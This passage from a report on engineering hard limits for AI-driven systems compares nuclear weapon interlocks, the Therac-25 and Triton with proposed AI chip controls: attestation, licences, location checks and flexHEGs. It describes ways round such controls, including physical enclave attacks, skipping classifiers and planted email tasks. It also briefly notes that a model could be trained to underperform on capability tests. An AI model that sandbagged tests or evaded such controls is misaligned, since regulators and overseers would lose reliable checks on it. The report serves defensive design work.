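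Asking the user for approval less often should help, but each approval may then authorise more. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with ten tasks, where a user can approve the whole email once instead of each action separately. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many interventions as their agent, which chooses between these options. But if the user skims the email and misses a planted task, her one approval covers that too. Tallam and Miller suggest matching the approval to the risk, so that an agent can read a calendar without asking but needs stronger authorisation to transfer money.

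Zabolotnii's design also requires that a qualified reviewer be available before the deadline. If nobody is, the system must wait or stop rather than treat silence as approval. An approval applies only to the version the reviewer saw, so an agent can't get permission for one drug rate and then substitute another. These rules don't ensure that reviewers read what they approve. A hospital that asks a nurse to confirm each rate should therefore also keep the software ceiling, and the confirm button shouldn't be able to override it.

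## Physical interlocks in weapons, medicine and industry

A limit set in software gives no protection against someone who can change the software. Engineers who build dangerous machines have therefore long used interlocks, devices that prevent a machine from acting unless a physical condition is met. A microwave oven won't heat with its door open because the door has to press a switch that completes the power circuit. Nuclear weapons have the most developed hardware interlocks.

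### Always and never

Sandia Lab News (2013), published by the US laboratory responsible for weapons' safety systems, gives the designers' premise that weapons "must always work when needed, but never work otherwise." These demands conflict because any switch that can block an accidental detonation can also fail to close when the president has ordered an attack.

Suppose that a switch has a one in 1,000 chance of closing in an accident, and the same chance of staying open when someone needs it to close. If the switches fail independently, engineers can trade one kind of failure against the other:

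| Arrangement | Closes in an accident | Fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two switches, and both must close | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 |
| Two switches, and either is enough | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Three switches, and any two are enough | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 333,000 |

A vote among three improves both "always" and "never" but takes more parts and space. Without one, a designer who wants more of "never" has to accept less of "always". In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted to add a switch to missile warheads that would close only when it sensed the conditions of a real flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The military's reluctance and the cost also delayed later improvements. In 1990, more than 20 years after Sandia recommended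 a new safety design, only half of US weapons had it.

### What the accidents showed

In early US weapons, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate in safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until then. But the military no longer expected to have time for assembly, so from the late 1950s manufacturers sealed the nuclear material inside. Safety then depended on switches, many of which closed when they received 28 volts from the aircraft, which a loose wire could also supply.

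In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened, much as it would have in an attack. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. A single low-voltage switch prevented detonation, and investigators knew of other flights on which that kind of switch had been in the wrong position.

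Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. By the rule of three, we can infer only that the chance of a detonation was probably below about 9% per accident. Some of the weapons didn't have their nuclear material inside, so even that limit is optimistic. Sandia's safety group also concluded in the late 1960s that there had been too few accidents for a useful estimate.

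Analysts had tried to calculate the risk instead, using complex models of how faults could combine. The calculations may have been correct, but nobody had tested the assumptions behind them. One was that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit. When Sandia's engineers burned real components, some circuit boards melted and made new connections. Plummer and Greenwood describe the mistake as expecting an accident to make a safety device out of "charred insulation or melted solder". The engineers put the results in a "burned board room" to show to managers and defence officials.

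### The Walske criteria

In 1968, Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set the numerical limits that US weapons designers still use. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire

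Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, adds that any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT counts.

The second limit applies once an accident has happened. Before 1968, some agencies had factored in the low chance of an accident, which made a weapon look safer without changing its design. Reporting jailbreaks as a share of all traffic can mislead in the same way.

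The criteria also settle part of the always/never conflict. A weapon has to be both safe and reliable in normal conditions but only safe in an accident, so engineers can design it to become permanently useless in a fire.

### Strong links, weak links and the coded signal

In response, Sandia developed a design that surrounds the parts needed for detonation with a barrier that keeps out stray energy. A perfect barrier would make the weapon completely safe but also unable to work, so the barrier has an opening controlled by strong links. A strong link is a rugged switch that stays locked through heat, impact and electrical faults, and closes only when it receives a particular coded signal.

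No switch can survive every fire, so the design also includes weak links. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate, designed to fail early, for instance by melting at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the switch to a steel combination lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar. The ice cream melts long before a fire is hot enough to soften the lock. In the same way, the weak link fails well before the switch does, and the weapon can no longer detonate.

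Most weapons have two strong links, each with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of failure. If they fail independently, together they meet the one-in-a-million limit. Engineers can test a part to one in 1,000, but Wolfgang points out that testing to one in a million would take far more parts than anyone would ever make for the weapons. Because the calculation depends on the links failing independently, designers use two different mechanisms. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that designers can't always make everything around the links independent too, partly because there isn't enough room.

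The coded signal has to be one that an accident won't produce. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare it to a route through a maze. Each step in the signal is one of two kinds, and the strong link checks the steps one at a time. A single wrong step locks it in the safe position. Within the weapon, the correct series is stored only in the strong link's metal teeth, so damaged electronics can't release the series by mistake.

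It would be easy to assume that an accident produces the two kinds of step at random. Suppose the code had ten steps, nine of kind A and one of kind B. Random signals would match it once in 1,024 tries. But if damaged wiring produced A nine times out of ten, the chance would be:

$$0.9^9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.04$$

That is about one in 26. With five steps of each kind, no such bias could raise the chance above one in 1,024. The order also matters, because a loose wire swinging between two contacts could produce a strictly alternating series. Spray and Cooper stress that "unknown and unknowable" does not mean random, and they choose codes for which randomness is the worst case.

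This arrangement also reduces what engineers have to prove safe. The cables and computers that carry the signal from the crew to the weapon can behave in any way in an accident, so engineers only have to analyse the device that holds the code and the strong link that checks it. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small for the same reason.

Plummer and Greenwood say that strong links have remained mechanical because of their "predictable and deterministic nature". Engineers chose the mechanism because it behaves predictably under conditions that nobody has specified in advance.

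### A lock against people

The coded signal usually isn't secret, because it protects against accidents such as fires. A thief could look it up, so many US weapons have a permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that requires a secret code. The United States developed these locks in the early 1960s, after inspectors found armed American weapons on allied aircraft with only one young sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. Later versions disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock.

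A weapon can have both a strong link that would not stop an informed thief and a secret-code lock that was not designed for fires. Each is sound against the threat it was designed for, but a buyer told only that the weapon "has a lock" would not know which one was meant.

The armed forces resisted the secret codes because they were another thing that could go wrong in a war. They eventually accepted them, partly because they could spread locked weapons over more bases with less fear of losing control of them. But the owner could still undermine a lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the unlock code on US land-based missiles was set to eight zeros for years. If he was right, the lock protected against almost nobody, even though it worked as designed. The Air Force has disputed his account, and the lock he described was on the launch system rather than inside the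 warhead.

### The Therac-25

The best-known medical case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine whose manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), removed its interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent the strong beam from firing without the target in place. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it carried over from earlier machines.

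At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds. The software had already started to set up the machine and didn't fully register the change, so the strong beam hit the patient without the target in place. The same sequence injured a second patient there a few weeks later, and both patients died.

A physicist elsewhere then found the same fault in the Therac-20, where it had blown fuses but harmed no patients because the hardware stopped the beam. The good record of the older machines therefore reflected the software and interlocks together. When AECL took that record as a reason to trust the software alone, it removed the interlocks that had protected patients. A developer would make the same mistake if it tested a model only behind a safety classifier and then, encouraged by the results, released the model without one.

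AECL also made numerical claims that it couldn't support. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a faulty switch, modified the machines, and said the change had made them at least five orders of magnitude safer. The machine at Yakima, Washington, received the modification in September 1985. That December, Leveson and Turner report, a woman treated there developed red stripes on her hip. She continued to be treated with the machine, and nobody acknowledged that it had malfunctioned until investigators understood later accidents.

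Better programming would have helped, but Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors. Most accidents involving computers happen because the requirements omit or mishandle some condition. A program can then do exactly what its specification says and still hurt someone, so a backup that doesn't rely on the same specification is valuable. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's retrospective 30 years later, reports that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

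### An attack on a safety system

Large industrial plants usually have separate computers for safety. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that these computers monitor the process and, if it drifts outside set limits, raise alarms and put the plant into a safe state, the condition that does the least harm. In a refinery, that usually means shutting down.

In August 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical refinery tried to reprogram the safety controllers using malware now known as Triton. According to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*, they got in through the plant's ordinary control system, which was connected to the safety system, and took over a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a US review of the incident, reports that the altered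 code failed a validation check and the safety system shut down the process. Staff found the malware when they investigated the shutdown.

The safe state worked only because the controller detected the change. If the altered code had passed the check, the plant could have kept running with no protection and no sign that anything was wrong. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that investigators later found the group behind the attack at a second facility, where it had spent almost a year in the network before reaching the safety workstation.

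The refinery's safety system was a physical device, separate from the main controller, but its limits were data that someone could rewrite remotely. To change the code in a strong link, an attacker would have to open the weapon and replace a piece of metal. Plants can't easily build their limits into hardware this way, because they need to adjust them when a process changes. They can fit a physical key switch that blocks reprogramming until someone at the controller turns it, but this fails if staff leave it unlocked for convenience. Extra controllers that vote on each decision protect against a broken component but not against an attacker who loads the same altered program into all of them.

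### What the devices have in common

Interlocks that have worked well check something simple, don't rely on the controller they restrain, and leave the machine in a known safe state. The table applies these three criteria to four devices.

| Device | What it checks | What could undermine its independence | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link | A fixed series of steps | A fault that affects both strong links | The weapon can't detonate |
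| Therac-20 interlocks | Whether the machine's parts are in position | Moving the check into the control software | The beam is off |
| Refinery safety system | Pressure, temperature and similar readings | A network connection to the plant's controller | The plant shuts down |
| Ventilator relief valve | Air pressure | A blockage in the valve | Excess air escapes, but the patient still needs air |

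A simple condition is useful only if it separates the dangerous case from the permitted one. At Goldsboro, the bomb's sensors could detect a fall, but an accidental fall looks much like an intended one. The later design therefore also requires a signal of human intent. A language model's answers contain no comparable signal for an interlock to measure.

Interlocks tend to become less independent over time. Engineers may add a network connection to avoid walking to the equipment, and an interlock that never seems to do anything looks like a needless expense. People are also more likely to remove a part if they don't know why it is there. Weaver describes how engineers who took up weapons work in the mid-2000s, after a gap of more than a decade, had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices.

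In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies one of Leveson's lessons to AI: high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A Therac-20 with faulty software could be safe because its interlocks turned off the beam. By the same reasoning, a hospital could use an unreliable model to run a machine, provided the machine can enter a safe state when the model is wrong.

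### Machines that can't stop

A radiation therapy machine is in a safe state when its beam is off. If an interlock cuts the beam, the patient misses part of a treatment and can usually have it later. But stopping protects the patient only if the machine stays stopped until someone has found the cause. After many faults, the Therac-25 only paused, and the operator could resume by pressing a single key. It paused so often for harmless reasons that operators got used to pressing it. In the first accident in Tyler, Texas, the machine stopped after the overdose and showed an obscure error message. The operator pressed the key, and the beam hit the patient again.

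A ventilator has no equivalent. It pushes air into the lungs of patients who can't breathe well enough on their own, and some would die within minutes if it stopped. Dobbe lists stopping an action too soon among the ways a controller can cause an accident, alongside acting wrongly, acting at the wrong time and not acting at all.

Engineers can still guarantee part of what the patient needs. A spring-loaded valve that opens at a set pressure protects the lungs from too much air, whatever the software does, and the ventilator can keep running while the valve is open. No valve can guarantee enough air, because the tube may come loose or the power may fail. A language model that adjusted the ventilator's settings could hand over to a simpler controller with fixed settings, as in the Simplex arrangement. But those settings might not suit a patient whose condition had changed, and the simpler controller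 would still need a working ventilator.

When a ventilator fails, the last resort is an alarm and a bag that a nurse squeezes by hand. The ventilator's safe state therefore depends on someone arriving within a few minutes. The hospital can make that likely by having enough staff on the ward, but it can't build that person's arrival into the machine.

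## Limits built into AI chips

A language model needs a processor to run its calculations, so engineers could put an interlock in the processor. Large models run on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do many multiplications at once. Circuits in or beside an accelerator can check who signed a program, count multiplications, measure time and identify the other chips the accelerator exchanges data with. Like an interlock that checks whether a door is closed, these circuits can test simple conditions, and the chip can stop working when one of them isn't met.

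A chip has no built-in way to tell what a request means. It multiplies the numbers that represent a question by the same weights whether the question is about gardening or a lethal dose of morphine. Telling the two apart takes a learned program, such as a safety classifier, which would still make mistakes if it were built into the chip.

### Signed start-up code

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and controls it. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer keeps a private key, which creates signatures, and builds the matching public key, which can only check them, into the chip. Secure boot then works in three steps:

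1. The manufacturer calculates a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with the private key.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates the hash of the firmware in its memory and checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the check fails, the chip doesn't run the firmware.

Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so some chips also store a version number and reject earlier versions. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that secure boot doesn't fully resist physical attacks, because someone who disturbs the power supply at the right moment can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned code. A valid signature also shows only who approved the firmware, so the chip will run faulty firmware if the manufacturer signs it.

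### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area where a processor keeps a program's data encrypted in memory so that other software on the machine can't read it. A hospital could use one to process patient records on a cloud company's computers without trusting the company's administrators. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper chips.

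The hospital also needs evidence that the distant machine is running the right software. Attestation provides this in a signed report, in four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The hospital sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The chip measures its firmware and settings by calculating their hashes, and signs these together with the random number.
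4. The hospital, or a service it trusts, checks both signatures and compares the hashes with the values for approved software.

In Nvidia's version, the company runs the checking service. Nvidia says the service compares a GPU's measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows the customer that a genuine chip had the expected firmware and configuration when it made the report. It doesn't show whether the firmware has bugs or what people are asking the model.

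The customer also has to trust Nvidia, which makes the chips, certifies the keys and supplies the reference values. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the system is proprietary and that researchers have few detailed specifications to check it against.

An attestation report on the GPU alone leaves out the CPU that loads the model and sends it work. Intel (2026) therefore offers a combined check of an enclave on the CPU and the attached Nvidia GPUs. The largest models run on many chips, and a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described how hard it is to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as one system.

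### Licences that expire

Firmware can also shut a chip down unless it has permission to keep running. Petrie and Aarne describe accelerators that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The regulator would sign a message containing the chip's identity and an expiry date. The chip would check the signature and stop after that date unless the authorisation was renewed. The regulator could make each renewal depend on evidence that the owner had kept to agreed rules.

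If a licence expires on a set date, the chip needs a clock its owner can't change, because an owner who could set the clock back could use one licence for ever. The licence could instead run out after a set number of operations. If a chip does at most $10^{15}$ operations a second, a licence for $7.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations would last 90 days at full speed, and longer if the chip were sometimes idle.

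Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Such licences for AI chips were still a proposal at the end of 2026.

### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its own key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time $t$, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies:

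$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Slow network equipment can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. To fake the location, a smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip and put it on another device near the landmark.

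Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports such checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. The think tank CSET puts accuracy at 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Accuracy in this range is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to detect a move to another building in the same city.

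A location check doesn't block anything unless the designer connects it to a licence or a switch. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are, but gave no start date. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The software only monitors chips, and Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia couldn't use it to switch off a smuggled one. The customer installs it, so a smuggler can leave it out. But if a chip that should be reporting fails to report, an auditor knows which one to ask about.

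### Limits on networking

Training a very large model takes thousands of AI chips that constantly exchange results. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing, alongside licences, a "fixed set" mechanism that would limit which chips can work together. Each chip would check the identities of the chips connected to it and exchange data at full speed only with those on its list. A company could buy 10,000 chips in sets of 100 and serve many customers with them, but it would struggle to train one very large model on all 10,000.

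The chips still need an outside connection to receive requests and return answers, and an owner could try to link the sets through it. The designer would have to make that connection slow enough to make large-scale training impractical but fast enough for ordinary use. This mechanism was also still a proposal at the end of 2026.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A built-in rule can become outdated, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device whose rules people can update. The device, called a flexHEG, would seal the accelerator and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor, which could sign claims about the accelerator's work or block work that broke a rule. In one version, the guarantee processor would do this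 by controlling the accelerator's network connection, so nobody would have to trust the accelerator's internal workings.

One possible rule is a limit on the computation used to train a model. A common estimate for language models is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Each guarantee processor could count the operations on its own chip and sign the count. Together, the processors could certify that the total was below $10^{25}$ without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained the model.

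A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping just below it, saving the weights and starting again as if it were a new run. The running total therefore has to stay with the weights. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting weights before they leave the device, so that only other flexHEGs can open them. A guarantee processor could include the total in the same encrypted file.

The device is still a concept, although there is a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large data centres by 2027. The table compares the four proposals at the end of 2026.

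| Proposal | What it measures | What it can block | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expiring licence** | The licence's signature, and the time or operations used | All work, or work above a set size | Proposed |
| **Location check** | The delay before a signed reply | Nothing by itself | Demonstrated on H100 chips; Nvidia plans to require its own location software for some customers |
| **Fixed set** | The identities of connected chips | Fast connections to other chips | Proposed |
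| **FlexHEG** | Data and instructions entering and leaving the accelerator | Work that breaks a programmed rule | Design studies and a partial prototype |

### Guaranteeing that a classifier runs

A chip that rejects unsigned weights protects a hospital's model from being swapped for another. Taalas's chips, which have the model's weights hard-wired into them, give the same protection. With either kind of chip, the approved model can still give a harmful answer.

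Petrie and colleagues also propose "controlled deployment", in which a model runs only with particular safeguards. The developer would encrypt the weights and approve one program that contains both the model and a safety classifier. The program would hold back every answer until the classifier had passed it. A chip would get the key to the weights only after its attestation report showed that it was running exactly this program. If an operator edited the program to skip the classifier, the program's hash would change and the chip wouldn't get the key.

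This would guarantee that the classifier checks every answer, but not that it classifies them correctly. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful answers would still miss 1%. The guarantee would mainly help against people who could otherwise avoid the check. A technician couldn't switch the classifier off, and a thief who copied the encrypted weights couldn't run them on his own computers. But an expert who found a wording that fooled the classifier would still get the harmful answer, even with the chip working as designed.

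Locking chips to signed programs could also slow repairs. Even if a developer retrained the classifier quickly, someone would have to approve and sign the new program before the chips could run it. The chips would also have to reject the old version, or an attacker could go back to the weaker classifier.

The same limitation applies to tests during training. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG could regularly test a model's abilities and stop training if the score passed a threshold. They acknowledge that a developer might train the model to do badly on the test, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. The device would ensure the test took place, but the score could still be misleading.

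If the approved program only compares a number to an upper limit, the chip can guarantee the result as well. This still assumes that the program and hardware work correctly and that nobody has extracted the keys.

### When the owner is the attacker

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced TEE.fail, an attack that defeats current enclaves. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and places equipment costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the attacker can then extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on those enclaves, so the attacker can also defeat Nvidia's attestation and run AI workloads without the protection.

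The memory encryption is part of the problem. In the affected processors, the same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can look for patterns. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says fixing this requires changes to the processor's hardware.

Intel replies in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope for its products. AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This makes sense for the products' usual purpose, since a customer who rents a machine in a guarded data centre mainly needs protection from other software and from staff who can't open the machine.

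Rules about AI chips have a different threat model. If a government licenses a company's chips, the company may be the attacker, and it can have unsupervised access to them for years. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines and notes that guarded data centres are harder to attack. This helps a hospital that trusts its cloud provider, but not a regulator who suspects the provider of cheating.

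Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of enclosure, one of which is tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can see if someone has opened it. They think this is enough for claims about past use, because nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. If 1% of a company's chips show signs of tampering, an inspector who checks 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, by the rule of three.

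But an inspection may come too late to prevent a forbidden training run. To guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure must be tamper-responsive, reacting before an attacker can get at the keys or bypass the rules. It could erase the keys, and perhaps blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the accelerator, much as a weak link disables a nuclear weapon in a fire. False alarms would be expensive. If each enclosure had a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 10 working chips a year.

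### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has focused on preventing chip smuggling. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to help keep advanced chips out of China and other restricted countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Congress still has to pass the bill, but has passed one every year for half a century.

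The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The term is broad enough to include software, changes to the hardware or periodic visits by auditors, so exporters might be able to comply without changing the chips. Commerce could also waive some requirements if they threatened US competitiveness.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" visits could be announced in advance, which would give a smuggler time to hide the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, since inspecting a random sample proves little if the owner can prepare for the visit.

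The industry's main trade group called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. In September, CSET found that checks based on reply times were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

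Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says in response that the Act explicitly forbids these. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring a mechanism such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still choose to add one. The Act would help officials find a smuggled chip but wouldn't stop the chip from working.

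### Privacy, keys and chips already sold

A monitoring system that reports on a chip's work could reveal a company's research or its customers' data. A location check needs very little information, because the landmark only has to identify the chip and time its reply. Nvidia's software collects much more, including temperature, power use and errors, but Nvidia lets customers see what it sends by publishing the code they install. Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be open to inspection, partly so that rival governments can check it for hidden controls.

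Whoever holds the signing keys controls the rules. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together set them. If four out of five states must sign any change, a thief would have to steal four keys to change the rules, but any two states could block an urgent repair. If the chip's owner holds the only key, the owner can change any rule at any time, so a regulator gains little from the rules.

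Petrie and colleagues try to rule out one kind of kill switch by separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely. But they also suggest that a chip could stop working unless it received an update about every three months. Anyone able to withhold the updates could then shut down every chip that needed them. The rules could permanently allow certain kinds of work, but someone would have to decide in advance which kinds to protect.

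None of this changes the chips that companies already own. A firmware update can add some checks to them, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that location checks would need only such an update and fewer than 500 landmarks worldwide. The owner still has to install the update, and the chip's existing security has to protect it. Engineers could also add a guarantee processor to an existing machine, for example by replacing its network card. Petrie and Aarne warn that an added part may be easier for an attacker to disconnect than one built into the chip.

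Building flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) into new accelerators would take an estimated one to four years, and older chips are expected to remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. On these estimates, if a manufacturer started in January 2027, the older chips would stop being useful for that purpose between late 2030 and late 2034. Even then, they could still run smaller models, including open models with no classifier attached.

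## A worked example with an infusion pump

Most hospital infusion pumps already check drug rates against limits. About 90% of US hospitals reported using "smart" pumps in 2018. A smart pump stores a drug library, a list of drugs with the limits the hospital has chosen for each.

### Soft and hard limits

If a nurse enters a rate outside a soft limit, the pump warns her, but she can override the warning. If the rate is outside a hard limit, she can't override the limit and has to change the rate or cancel the infusion.

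*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit warnings and 97.8% of the warnings that appear when someone changes the rate by a large percentage in one step. Many of these overrides may have been right, because doctors often raise a dose on purpose and the records don't give reasons, but a warning that staff override this often can't support a guarantee. The researchers work for the pump maker Baxter, and their data cover only one type of pump.

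Hard limits do better than soft ones, which staff can override. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 370,000 infusion starts in a neonatal intensive care unit. Staff overrode 79% of the warnings about exceeding a soft maximum. The hard maximum stopped 160 attempts, some of them at 7 to 29 times the limit. The researchers reviewed 20 of the 160 and found 15 real discrepancies. In the other 5, a nurse may have been running the pump fast to fill the tubing.

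But only 60% of the drugs and fluids in that unit's library had a hard maximum. In addition, 13% of infusions ran in basic mode, in which the nurse enters everything by hand and the library's limits don't apply. In Souza and colleagues' larger sample, about 4% did. The neonatal nurses used basic mode partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they needed. A nurse who meets a hard limit can also cancel the infusion and start it again in basic mode.

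### The 2015 warning

A hard limit that stops a nurse may not stop someone who controls the pump's software. In July 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals about Hospira's Symbiq pump. According to the American Hospital Association (2015), an unauthorised user could reach the pump through a hospital's network and change the dose. The FDA knew of no case of this happening in a hospital, but it urged hospitals to move to other pumps as soon as possible. CISA's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015) estimated that an attacker would need only medium skill.

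CISA suggested disconnecting the pump from the network, but warned that staff would then have to update each drug library by hand, which is laborious and prone to error. The connection that exposed the pump to attackers also helped keep its limits correct. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists later warnings about other pumps, including one in 2022 that a nearby attacker might be able to make an insulin pump deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA knows of no injuries from any flaw on its list.

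### Adding a language model

Some pumps already take commands from other computers. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires such a pump to keep working safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. The pump must also store a record of every command and delivery, and keep treatment safe if the connection fails, for example by returning to a preset rate. A separate FDA rule covers software that uses glucose readings to calculate doses and sends them to a pump.

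In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026), a language model proposes insulin doses, and fixed code reduces any dose that would leave too much active insulin in the body. The code also blocks extra insulin when glucose is falling fast towards a dangerous level. Sarkar claims that this makes the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations", but tested the system only on simulated patients.

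In simulated adults, the better of the two models tested had a failure rate of 1.6%, with failure defined as glucose below 40 or above 600 milligrams per decilitre. A conventional method's rate was 0.35%, although it had information about meals, which the model lacked. Fixed code can limit the dose without keeping glucose in a safe range, so a guarantee should name something the limit directly controls, such as the dose.

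### Writing the guarantee

In this example, a hospital lets a language model set the rate of a patient's morphine infusion once an hour. The doctors have decided that the patient must get no more than 10 ml an hour. The pump's details and failure rates are invented.

The model sends a proposed rate to the pump's main software, which rejects anything above 10 ml an hour. A separate limiter, a small circuit with its own flow sensor and no network connection, cuts power to the motor if too much drug flows. A technician sets the limiter with a switch inside the case.

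"No more than 10 ml an hour" needs a closer definition, because a pump could deliver all 10 ml in six minutes and then stop, which might kill the patient. The engineers therefore set the ceiling at 1 ml in any six minutes, which also keeps the hourly total within 10 ml. The limiter has to act slightly before that point. If the motor can pump at most 100 ml an hour and takes one second to stop, another 0.03 ml gets through. If the sensor can also read up to 5% low, the limiter must act when the measured volume reaches:

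$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.03) \approx 0.92 \text{ ml}$$

So the pump can run steadily at about 9.2 ml an hour, and the patient loses a little of the permitted range. The guarantee, in the four parts that any guarantee has to state, is then:

- Event: the pump never delivers more than 1 ml in any six minutes.
- Inputs: this holds for anything the model writes and any command that arrives over the network.
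- Attacker: he may control the hospital's network, the model and the pump's main software, but he can't touch the pump, the tubing or the bag.
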